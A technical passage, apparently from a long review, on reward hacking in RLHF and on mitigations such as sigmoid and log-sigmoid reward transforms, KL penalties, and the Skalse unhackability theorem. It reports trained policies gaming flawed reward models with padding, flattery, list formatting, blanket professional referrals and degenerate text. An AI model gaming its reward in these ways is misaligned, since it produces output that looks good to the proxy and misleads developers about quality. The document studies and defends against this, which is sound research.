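With the raw score and β = 1, the weights are 0.30 × e² = 2.22 for A, 0.69 × e⁰ = 0.69 for B and 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48 for C. They add up to 4.39, so C's share is 34%. A sigmoid centred on B changes the three rewards to 0.881, 0.5 and 0.993, and the same calculation gives C 1.4%. In the table's third option, developers who can recognise C subtract a penalty of 4 from its score, which leaves it with 1.

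| Reward | β | A (good) | B (ordinary) | C (exploit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| Raw score | 1 | 50.5% | 15.7% | 33.8% |
| Raw score | 0.2 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 38.3% | 60.2% | 1.4% |
| Sigmoid | 0.2 | 71.4% | 24.5% | 4.2% |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 9.8% | under 0.1% | 90.2% |
| Raw score, C less 4 | 1 | 75.6% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
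| Raw score, C less 4 | 0.2 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At β = 1 the sigmoid almost eliminates the exploit, but it also shrinks the difference between A and B, so the policy gives the ordinary response 60% of the time. Developers who want more improvement have to lower β. At 0.2 the result is good, with the policy giving A 71% of the time and C 4% of the time. At 0.02 the policy mostly produces the exploit.

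C overtakes A at the point where the reward difference outweighs A's head start in the reference policy, which writes A 30 times as often:

β = (f(r_C) − f(r_A)) / log 30

For the raw score this gives 3 / 3.40 = 0.88, and for the sigmoid 0.1125 / 3.40 = 0.033. The sigmoid delays the takeover until β is about 27 times smaller but doesn't prevent it.

The delay is still useful. With the raw score, no value of β gives A more than 55%, because C is already growing while B is still shrinking. With the sigmoid, A reaches 87% at a β of about 0.09. The sigmoid raises A's peak, rather than only slowing the policy's progress along the same curve, because it shrinks the gap between A and C far more than the gap between B and A. This result depends on the numbers in the example. If the exploit were as common as A in the reference policy, C would lead at every β under either reward.

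A correct penalty instead reverses the ranking of A and C, so lowering β drives the exploit's probability toward zero. But the penalty must be larger than C's three-point lead. If it is only 2, C still has the higher reward and becomes more likely than A once β falls below 0.29. A penalty that is too small only postpones the exploit, as the sigmoid does. The penalty must also apply to the right response. If the detector mistakes A for C and takes 4 points off both, A drops to −2 and C again has the highest reward.

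A hard cap is a borderline case because it gives all scores above the cap the same value, so it isn't strictly order-preserving. With a cap at 2, A and C tie, their odds stay at 30 to 1 whatever β is, and C's probability never exceeds about 3%. A cap at 3 would leave C ahead. But the cap at 2 also removes any extra reward for an excellent answer over a good one if both score above 2.

Any such transform also needs centred scores because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a non-linear transform is sensitive to the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. If the reward model scored every response to this prompt ten points higher, an uncentred sigmoid would turn all three scores into almost exactly 1, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from.

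### How close a proxy must be to be safe

The sigmoid preserves the ranking of responses but can change the ranking of policies, which are mixtures of responses. A policy that always writes A has an average raw score of 2, while one that writes B half the time and C half the time averages 2.5. After the sigmoid, the averages are 0.88 and 0.75, so the order reverses. For the same reason, it is very hard for any proxy to be safe, even one that ranks individual responses correctly.

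Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition of safety. Let J₁(π) be a policy's average return under the proxy and J₂(π) its return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, on a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ improves the proxy but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no sequence of improvements on the proxy can reduce the true return. A constant reward is trivially unhackable, since no policy can improve on any other under it.

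Their main theorem is that if two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial, they must rank all the policies in exactly the same order, so a nontrivial proxy must be perfect. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that the set includes some policy and every policy you can get by changing its probabilities by a sufficiently small amount.

For a single prompt, a policy's average reward is a weighted sum, Σ π(y) r(y), so policies with equal reward lie on a flat surface. If the proxy and the true reward don't order policies identically, either their surfaces cross or the two rewards increase in opposite directions. Near a crossing, there is a wedge between the surfaces where the proxy is higher and the true reward is lower than at the crossing. A small step into this wedge is a hack, and such a step is always possible in an open set of policies.

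Skalse and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a cleaning robot. Cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is each worth one point, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's policy fixes which rooms it cleans, this proxy is unhackable. If the policy can include chance, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the bedroom nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy score by 0.1 and loses almost half the true reward.

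Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when developers consider only policies whose proxy return is within any small distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It also holds for the set of all policies that give every action some probability, because that set is open, and language models normally give every token some probability. A network of fixed size can't represent every such policy, so the theorem applies to a real model only approximately. For a finite set of policies, such as twenty saved checkpoints, some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, but the developers' own proxy isn't guaranteed to be one.

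The theorem implies that a shaped reward is unhackable over such a broad set of policies only if it orders them exactly as the intended objective does, and a developer who still needs a proxy cannot confirm that it does. Potential-based shaping keeps the proxy's ordering of policies, so a hackable proxy stays as hackable as before. Transforms and penalties can make particular exploits less attractive, but some exploit will still exist. Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent hacking, developers have to restrict the possible policies, control the optimisation, or give up on optimising a reward altogether.

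The definition is stricter than most developers need, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A hackable proxy needn't lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies where the proxy and the true reward diverge. Under the definition, a tiny loss also counts the same as a disastrous one. So does good behaviour that the proxy undervalues, as when a robot rewarded for washing dishes could solve climate change instead, although training on the proxy would be unlikely to find that behaviour.

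*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes defining hacking relative to a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, which excludes proxies that were never reasonable. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition, hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy.

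The three-response example meets this definition. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 0 and −1. Across the reference policy's responses, the correlation between the scores and the true values is 0.81, because C is so rare that its score hardly affects the correlation. Yet the policy that maximises the raw score always writes C and has a true value of −1, compared with 0.59 for the reference policy. A high correlation before training is therefore little help in predicting which responses optimisation will favour. The definition also suggests a more modest aim for shaping, which is to end training with a better policy than the one it started from.

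### Three classes of flaw

Whether a shaping term can reach the flaw depends on what developers know, or could find out, about the responses that the reward model overrates.

**Inflated extreme scores.** The reward model may score ordinary responses reasonably accurately but give wildly high scores to a few strange ones. A saturating transform or a cap can flatten scores above the point where they stop being trustworthy. Developers need to know roughly where that point is, but not what the strange responses look like. Wang and colleagues advise setting the reference score at the level of a good response that the policy can achieve and the reward model can still score meaningfully. Their default is the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores.

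Disagreement between several reward models can also help identify individual responses with inflated scores, provided the models don't share the error. A KL penalty helps because strange responses are rare under the reference policy, but it can fail when the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not rare enough under that policy.

Reward shaping can't correct an error that runs through the whole range of scores. If the reward model adds half a point for padding to good and bad answers alike, the transform receives only the total score, so it can't distinguish half a point of padding from half a point of substance.

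**Flaws that developers can name and detect.** These include padding, stock phrases and flattery. A penalty needs a detector that works on new responses as well as the ones that revealed the problem. It also needs an estimate of how much proxy reward the flaw wrongly earns. In the example, the penalty on C had to exceed three points. A penalty that is too low leaves the flaw rewarded, and one that also falls on good responses creates a new flaw. Developers can start to penalise a flaw they hadn't identified before training if a person or a judge model can recognise the bad pattern in the policy's outputs during the run.

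**Errors that evaluators cannot see** come from the judgements themselves, as when raters in the study by Wen and colleagues approved convincing wrong answers. The reward model may reproduce those judgements faithfully. Reward models trained on the same comparisons will agree with one another, and a judge model may approve the same wrong answers.

If a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one look the same on everything a shaping term measures, the term adjusts both scores by the same amount, whatever its formula. If the wrong answer has the higher raw score, it will still score higher after an order-preserving transform. A KL penalty can slow the shift towards the wrong answer, but it also slows useful learning.

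Developers need evidence from outside the existing judgements, such as a test suite, a source document and enough time to read it, or questions with known answers. They can sometimes use it to build a detector and penalise the error like any other flaw they can name. They may do better to correct the comparisons and retrain the reward model, though that no longer counts as shaping.

Developers can place a flaw in one of these classes by sorting the policy's responses by raw score and asking careful raters to judge a sample from each band, including some questions with known answers. If quality rises with the score and then drops sharply in the top band, the highest scores are inflated. If the overrated responses share a feature that someone can describe, a penalty is worth trying. If the raters approve of every band but accuracy on the known answers falls as the score rises, the developers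 need better evidence before they choose any shaping term.

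## Transforming the reward model's score

Transforming the score is the natural fix when the reward model's highest scores are inflated, but the results depend heavily on the formula. Fu and colleagues ran the same PPO training with several transforms, and some of the resulting policies clearly beat the SFT model while others lost almost every comparison to it.

| Transform | Shaped reward | Range |
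|---|---|---|
| Standardising | (r − μ) / s | no limits |
| Clipping | r, held between μ − s and μ + s | moves with μ and s |
| Fixed ceiling | min(r, c) | at most c |
| Min-max scaling | (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | 0 to 1 |
| Contrastive reward | r − r_ref | no limits |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred reward (LSC) | log σ(r − r_ref) | below 0, with no floor |
| Sigmoid of the centred reward (PAR) | σ(r − r_ref) | 0 to 1 |

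Here μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores during training, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores so far. r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, usually one generated by the reference policy. When there are several reference responses, the contrastive reward and PAR average the formula's value over them.

### Rescaling and clipping

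Standardising and min-max scaling only shift the score and divide it by a number. The shift doesn't affect the optimum under a KL penalty. Dividing the score by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s:

r/s − β · log(π/π₀) = (1/s) · [r − βs · log(π/π₀)]

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and run from −10 to 10. With a KL coefficient (β) of 0.005, standardising the scores is then like raising β to 0.01, and min-max scaling them is like raising it to 0.1. This may explain why the two methods performed so differently for Fu and colleagues, who used a β of 0.005 throughout. The standardised run ended with a length-controlled win rate of 0.03% against the SFT model, compared with 67.0% for the min-max run. Under min-max scaling, the effective KL coefficient also rises during training, because each new record score widens the range.

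Clipping can fail to prevent reward hacking when the ceiling moves. Here the ceiling is one standard deviation above the running mean, so when the policy finds a way to raise its scores, the mean and the ceiling rise too. The clipped run ended at 0.0%. A fixed ceiling doesn't have this problem. In a separate test over two epochs (passes through the training prompts), a lower fixed ceiling gave a higher win rate and a lower proxy reward.

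Meta's Llama 2 chat models are a production example of linear rescaling. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used the inverse sigmoid to convert reward-model outputs between 0 and 1 back into unbounded scores, then standardised them before subtracting the KL penalty. The aim was to stabilise training and balance the score against the penalty, whose coefficient β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Inverting the sigmoid removed the saturation that PAR adds, and the team relied on other safeguards against reward hacking.

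The contrastive reward comes from Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), and Fu and colleagues give its formula as the average of r − r_ref over several reference responses. For a fixed set of references, it subtracts a number that depends only on the prompt, which can't change the best policy. It can still make PPO training easier, because the critic no longer has to learn that the reward model scores every answer to some prompts much higher. Wang and colleagues tested centring alone on a helpfulness task and found no change in performance. Centring is mainly useful for preparing the score for a non-linear transform.

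### Deriving the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues derive their transform from a description of the policy they want. Suppose each response is either good or not good for its prompt, and P(good | x, y) is the probability that response y is good. A natural target is a policy that writes what the reference policy would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y) / P(good | x)

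One could produce the same distribution without any training, by sampling responses from the reference policy and keeping each one with probability P(good | x, y). To make the selection stricter or more lenient, Wang and colleagues raise this probability to the power 1/β:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A β of 1 gives the plain filter. A β of 0.5 squares the probability, as if two independent judges both had to approve the response, and a β of 0.005 raises it to the 200th power, as if 200 judges had to approve.

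The KL-penalised objective with a reward u has its optimum at a policy proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(u/β). The two expressions agree when eᵘ equals P(good | x, y), so the right reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good:

u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y)

The reward model was trained on comparisons, so it has no direct estimate of this probability. Wang and colleagues therefore define a good response as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference response. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that preference as σ(r − r_ref), and the transform follows:

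u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

This derivation explains the factors of 10 and 1.01 in the earlier example, where two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores, the factor is the ratio of their odds of winning (99 to 1 and 999 to 1), which is about 10. With transformed scores, it is the ratio of their probabilities of winning, which is about 1.01.

Below the reference score, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line. Raising a response's score from five points below the reference to three points below increases the transformed reward by 1.96, nearly the full two points, while raising it from three points above to five points above adds only 0.04. Training therefore rewards improving poor responses much more than pushing up the scores of good ones.

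The derivation assumes that the reward model's preferences are right. If the reward model gives a keyword-stuffed answer a 99.9% chance of beating the reference, the formula counts that answer as good. The transform only removes most of the extra reward for adding even more keywords.

### Evidence for the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues tested LSC with small models on Anthropic's helpfulness (44,000) and harmlessness (42,000) comparisons. For each property, they trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on half of the comparisons and used the other half for PPO. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and each run lasted 20,000 steps.

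The team took the reference score for harmlessness from variations on "I can't answer that", since a refusal is harmless enough. Helpfulness has no such stock answer, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the SFT model and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. They set the reference at one standard deviation above the mean, which is about the 85th percentile if the scores follow a normal distribution. With the predictors trained, new prompts need no extra sampling.

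They repeated the training at many values of β and compared policies at the same KL divergence. At every KL level, the policies trained on LSC did better than those trained on raw scores under two evaluators. One was a larger reward model, which counted a response as a win if it outscored 85% of the SFT model's responses for helpfulness, or 95% for harmlessness. The other was a larger PaLM 2 model that compared responses directly, in both orders. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller one, so the two may share some errors. Its pass-or-fail test also resembles the goal LSC was designed for. Neither objection applies to the PaLM 2 judge, though it has the usual weaknesses of a judge model.

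At about the same KL divergence, the LSC policy wrote fewer responses with very high or very low scores than the policy trained on raw scores. It also relied much less on two shortcuts. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to format their answers as lists, and policies trained on raw harmlessness scores kept telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The team found the second shortcut by running a topic model over the responses of a heavily optimised policy, so they didn't have to guess it in advance.

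Applying the log-sigmoid without centring made performance worse than using raw scores. Without centring, zero is the reference for every prompt, even though each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. If the responses to a prompt all score far below zero, the log-sigmoid leaves their scores almost unchanged. If they all score far above zero, it is almost flat, so training stops improving responses that may still be poor.

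### From the log-sigmoid to the sigmoid

Fu and colleagues leave out the logarithm and use σ(r − r_ref) directly. They call this Preference As Reward (PAR) because the formula gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. The average PAR reward is therefore a predicted win rate.

The logarithm makes LSC penalise terrible answers much more than PAR does. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of beating the reference on every prompt, while another has a 99% chance on half the prompts and a 1% chance on the rest. PAR gives both an average of 0.5. LSC gives the first −0.69 and the second −2.31, so it strongly favours the policy without terrible answers. PAR also gives little reward for improving a terrible answer. Moving from five points below the reference to three points below raises the reward by 0.04 under PAR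 and by 1.96 under LSC.

PAR bounds the reward both below and above, and Fu and colleagues think both bounds matter for PPO. The critic is trained on squared error, so a few extreme rewards can dominate its training. Its predictions and the advantages computed from them then become unreliable, and the policy takes steps that are too large. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the critic's loss was much steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

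"Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF" proposes that a shaped reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Tests of several variants support the second principle. Sigmoid-like functions, including the hyperbolic tangent, gave higher win rates on centred scores than on uncentred ones. With a curve that starts slowly and rises late, σ(3(z − 3)) for a centred reward z, the policy learnt slowly and then began reward hacking. The curve's slope is only 0.0004 at z = 0, where training begins, but 0.75 at z = 3, where the score is less trustworthy.

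The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. One theorem limits the variance of the total reward to 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, but the PPO runs used γ = 1, which makes this limit infinite. Another proves that the sigmoid has the lowest variance among unbiased estimates of the preference probability. In effect, this means that a constant reward of 0.8 varies less than a reward that is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. It doesn't show that a sigmoid is better than LSC or min-max scaling.

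PAR takes little compute to run. Fu and colleagues used ten reference responses per prompt by default, but using one gave similar curves for both the proxy reward and the win rate. Using none, which leaves a plain sigmoid of the raw score, gave much worse results.

### One epoch, nine methods

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and about 33,000 training prompts. Besides the transforms, Fu and colleagues tested three methods that change the reward model itself. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates length from quality, and the third discourages large scores during reward model training. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, to compare each policy with the SFT model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

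| Method | Length-controlled win rate after one epoch | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Standardised | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| LSC | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Smaller scores in reward-model training | 0.0% | 69.4% |

After one epoch, the differences on AlpacaEval were large. PAR led, with min-max scaling 3.8 points behind, though a gap of that size on 805 prompts could be due to chance. PAR also had the highest score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, with 5.06 against 4.56 for the SFT model and 1.93 for the unshaped run. LSC scored 4.82, above both WARM and the SFT model, so the two benchmarks give different indications of how badly the LSC run had deteriorated. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch,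 PAR kept its win rate while min-max scaling and WARM declined.

For the last column, Fu and colleagues took each method's checkpoint with the highest win rate on their test set. All nine checkpoints scored between 69% and 72% on the benchmark. PAR came seventh, although the differences are too small to rank the methods reliably. A developer who had trained on raw scores and stopped at the right checkpoint would have had a policy as good as PAR's.

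PAR lengthens the period in which a team can safely stop training, but Fu and colleagues say it does not improve peak performance. The longer period helps because finding the right checkpoint takes frequent evaluation with something better than the proxy reward. PAR offers much less to a team that already tests twenty checkpoints with a good independent judge.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that LSC improved results at the same KL divergence. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models, data, reference scores and measures of success. LSC does have the highest best-checkpoint score in the table, but only by 1.6 points. It is still unclear whether a saturating transform raises the peak or only delays the decline after it.

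### How much a stronger KL penalty would have done

In the main comparison, a penalty coefficient β of 0.005 barely restrained the unshaped run. Fu and colleagues also trained on unshaped scores for two epochs with larger coefficients, and raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the win rate and lowered the proxy reward. They present this as evidence that rewards should be bounded, but it also suggests that some of PAR's lead comes from comparing it with an unusually weak penalty.

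PAR works partly by making the KL penalty heavier, relative to the raw score, as responses score further above the reference. At any point on the curve, the effective KL coefficient in units of raw score is β divided by the slope of the transform. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a centred reward of zero, so a β of 0.005 acts like 0.02. At a centred reward of three, the slope is 0.045 and the effective coefficient is 0.11, and at five the coefficient is 0.75. Fu and colleagues don't make this calculation.

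A fixed penalty of 0.1 would restrain the policy from the start, so the sigmoid may allow faster early progress for the same protection later. Testing this would require tuning β separately for raw scores and for PAR, then plotting an independent measure against KL divergence for both. The benchmark comparison above does not test this because it gives every method the same β.

Wang and colleagues came closer to a fair test by using different ranges of KL coefficients for raw scores and LSC. For helpfulness, β ran from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores and from about 0.02 to 0.14 with LSC. They chose smaller values for LSC because a saturated reward pushes the policy less, so it needs a weaker penalty to reach the same KL divergence. Adding a saturating transform without lowering β therefore also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward.

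### Where the score stops being reliable

Because PAR's reward is a predicted win rate, developers can check it against a real one. Fu and colleagues plotted the reward model's average preference for the policy over the reference against the win rate measured using DeepSeek-V3. For all the transforms, the two agreed at first, but the win rate dropped once the predicted preference passed about 0.8. For the three methods that change the reward model, the two had no clear relationship, even though one of these methods, WARM, produced a reasonably good policy.

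A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a centred reward of log 4, or about 1.4 points. The sigmoid is still steep there, with a slope of 0.16, or 64% of its maximum, so PAR keeps rewarding higher scores well after they have stopped predicting better answers. It restrains the policy because each further increase in score adds less reward, and because even the best possible response can gain only another 0.2.

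The threshold also appeared in raw scores. In the main experiment, the unshaped, standardised, clipped and LSC runs all began to deteriorate when the proxy reward reached about 6. The runs with PAR and min-max scaling never reached 6 within the epoch. This suggests that PAR kept the policy out of the region where the reward model fails but did not make that region safe, which fits the best-checkpoint results.

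Both the win rates and the calibration depend on DeepSeek-V3's judgements. In the paper's human check, two authors agreed on 78% of 200 pairs. That check is precise enough to confirm a collapse to 0.1%, but not to show which of two methods is better when they are three or four points apart.

### Why GRPO weakens the effect

In the tests on four base models, PAR's advantage depended on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues report that with GRPO, PAR had a win rate of 0.62 on Llama3.1-8B, compared with 0.52 for unshaped scores, but 0.81 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.84. They limited their test sets to 256 prompts, so the first difference is only slightly larger than chance could produce, and the second is well within what chance could produce. On Gemma2-2B, GRPO showed no reward hacking even with unshaped scores, and PAR was only slightly better late in training.

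The original GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so standardising or min-max scaling them first has no effect on the advantages. A non-linear transform such as the sigmoid does change the advantages, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also notes, but dividing by the standard deviation undoes the shrinking of score differences that helps the sigmoid protect against reward hacking.

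To illustrate with a calculation that is not from any of these papers, suppose four responses to a prompt have centred rewards of 5, 6, 7 and 8, all far into the range where the scores can't be trusted.

| Centred reward | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the sigmoid | 0.9933 | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 |
| GRPO advantage, raw scores | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| GRPO advantage, after the sigmoid | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

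The sigmoid leaves a gap of only 0.0064 between the best and worst scores. With PPO and a β of 0.005, the KL penalty then limits the change in the odds between the two responses to a factor of about 3.6. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation of 0.0025, which widens the gap to 2.56, almost as large as the 2.68 it would produce from raw scores. The sigmoid still reduces the top response's advantage by about a third, but the overall update is about as large as it would be without the sigmoid.

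GRPO and Fu and colleagues' PPO code both normalise advantages. GRPO usually applies its KL penalty outside the advantages, so the penalty gains no weight when the scores saturate. The PPO code includes the penalty in the reward, so it makes up a larger share of the variation in reward when the scores saturate.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same effect in language-model agents that earn a small extra reward for progress. When every attempt in a group fails, the main reward is identical for all of them, so the extra reward becomes the largest remaining difference. Dividing by the standard deviation scales it to full size however small its coefficient is, so limiting the reward doesn't limit the update. The effect ends only when the differences are tiny compared with the constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero (10⁻⁶ by default in that paper's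 framework). In the example above, all four scores would have to be about eight points higher before the constant halved the advantages.

Standardising scores within a group also gives GRPO some protection of its own. In a group of five, the size Fu and colleagues used, no advantage can exceed 2, however extreme the score. One inflated score therefore can't cause the enormous update it can cause when PPO uses raw scores. Fu and colleagues suggest that GRPO resisted hacking in their Gemma runs because it has no critic to destabilise. The limit on advantages may be another part of the explanation.

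Developers can drop the division by the standard deviation, as some later versions of GRPO do. The saturated group would then produce advantages of about −0.004 to 0.002 and barely move the policy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) provides some independent evidence for this choice. It treats each score as the response's true value plus random noise. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and dividing by that spread makes the noise as large as real differences in quality. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, dropping the division improved both win rates and response diversity. The experiment didn't combine this change with a sigmoid, though the two should work well together.

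### An outside comparison, and DPO

A comparison by another group offers only limited support for PAR. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PAR as one of several rivals to the group's own method, using GRPO with the division by the standard deviation. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a judge model gave PAR 0.849 and unshaped GRPO 0.835 with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and 0.876 and 0.867 with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Another rival, which filters the responses before each update, scored higher than PAR in both cases.

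But PAR probably had little or no effect in these runs, because the reward model's scores were so small. The average proxy reward rose only from about 0.05 before training to 0.08 after. Over such a narrow range the sigmoid is almost linear, and GRPO cancels linear transforms. Unless the team scaled up the scores first, PAR and unshaped GRPO were almost the same method, and the differences between their results are mostly due to chance.

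Their mathematics experiments have a similar limitation. The reward was either 0 or 1, and GRPO's standardisation removes the effect of any increasing transform of two values. PAR scored 39.3 against 39.8 for unshaped GRPO on the smaller model and 55.0 against 54.8 on the larger one. These differences give an idea of how much results vary between runs of effectively the same method.

DPO is a stronger baseline for judging reward shaping than a collapsed PPO run. It needs no reward model during training, so it takes less compute than PPO with any transform, and Fu and colleagues found that it often matched or beat PAR. DPO can overoptimise too, but a developer who has a fixed set of preference comparisons should still include it as a baseline.

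### Setting a transform

The sigmoid transform assumes that scores are in Bradley-Terry units, so their scale is the first thing to check. Some reward models use another scale, and some are overconfident. Developers can correct for both by replacing σ(r − r_ref) with σ(k(r − r_ref)) and choosing k so that the predicted preferences match the frequencies in held-out human comparisons. If k is far too small, the transform has almost no effect, and if it is far too large, the reward becomes nearly binary.

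The reference score sets where the curve levels off. LSC keeps a nearly constant slope below the reference, so it suits a high one, such as the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores. PAR is steepest at the reference and nearly flat far below it. It works better with the score of an ordinary SFT response as the reference, because the policy starts training at about that level. If the reference were five points above the policy's usual score, PAR's initial slope would be 0.007 instead of 0.25, and the policy would learn slowly for the same reason as with the late-rising curve.

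During training, developers can compare the reward model's predicted win rate, the average of σ(k(r − r_ref)), with an independent judge's win rate against the same reference responses. When the predicted rate keeps rising and the judge's doesn't, the policy has reached the point where the reward model's scores stop being informative. Fu and colleagues found this point at a preference of 0.8 for their reward model, but a more accurate model should remain reliable for longer. If the point comes at a lead of 1.4, developers can cap the centred reward, r − r_ref, at 1.4 before applying the sigmoid. The policy then gets no extra reward for a higher score, even when the answer is excellent.

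## Limiting how far the policy moves

Unlike a saturating transform, a limit on how far the policy moves does not require an estimate of where the reward model's scores stop being reliable. It assumes that the reward model is most accurate on text like the reference policy's.

### A charge on every token

The per-token KL penalty lowers the reward for tokens that the trained policy makes more likely than the reference policy does, and raises it for tokens that it makes less likely. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its replies with "Okay" and the trained policy opens 60% that way. Each "Okay" then lowers the reward by β · log 60, or 4.1β, while every other opening raises it by 0.9β. The average penalty is 2.1β per reply.

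*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of training its reasoning model with GRPO, uses another expression, π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1, to penalize each sampled response. Over many samples this averages to the KL divergence, but it is never negative, so the penalty never becomes a bonus for any single sample.

The penalty in its usual RLHF form comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI experiment with GPT-2. The researchers used the penalty to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid and to stop it from repeating the same few outputs. In their story-continuation tasks, raters judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!"

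The KL penalty keeps text fluent even when the reward is badly wrong. In one of these runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still kept the model's output close to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, which the bug turned into high rewards, so the model learnt to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. The team didn't notice until training had finished.

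### Choosing β

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one point of reward offsets the penalty on 1/β nats. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. One standard deviation of reward therefore offset the penalty on 10 nats when they summarized news articles, with a β of 0.1, and about 33 nats when they summarized Reddit posts, with a β of 0.03. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings of InstructGPT were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. *DeepSeek-R1* used a β of 0.001.

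Developers can't just copy these values, because the right β depends on the scale of the reward and the length of the responses. The summaries in the 2019 experiment had at most 75 tokens, while DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768. If the penalty adds up over tokens, a drift of 0.05 nats per token comes to under 4 nats for the longest summary and over 1,600 for the longest DeepSeek response.

Developers can get a first estimate of β from a pilot run with a weak penalty. Training with a penalty settles roughly where one more nat of KL divergence raises the proxy reward by β, so the estimate is the slope of the proxy reward at the KL divergence where the independent measure of quality peaked. If the proxy reward rose by 0.2 points as the KL divergence went from 18 to 22 nats around that peak, the slope is 0.05, and a new run with a β of 0.05 should settle near the same KL divergence. PPO doesn't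 take the most efficient path, so it is worth also trying values about three times higher and lower and using the independent measure to choose between them.

### Holding the KL divergence at a target

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target for the KL divergence and let β vary:

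error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the policy's KL divergence is 10% above the target, β rises by 1%. β can't change by more than 2% in one update, so it needs at least 35 updates to double. The style runs had nearly 2,000 batches, which left plenty of time for β to adjust. The targets, measured over 24 tokens of text, were 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones.

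A controller can still let the policy move too far. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive β, starting at 0.05, in which the policy moved so far that the KL penalty came to dominate the reward. The reward then began to fall midway through training. A slow controller may contribute to this, since the policy can overshoot before β rises enough to restrain it.

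Some teams add a hard limit. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which trains models to write in several styles at once, searched starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because in the team's experience runs above that limit went with repetitive reward hacking. The limit suits those models and text lengths, so other projects would have to find their own.

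### Why a rare, enormous score costs almost nothing

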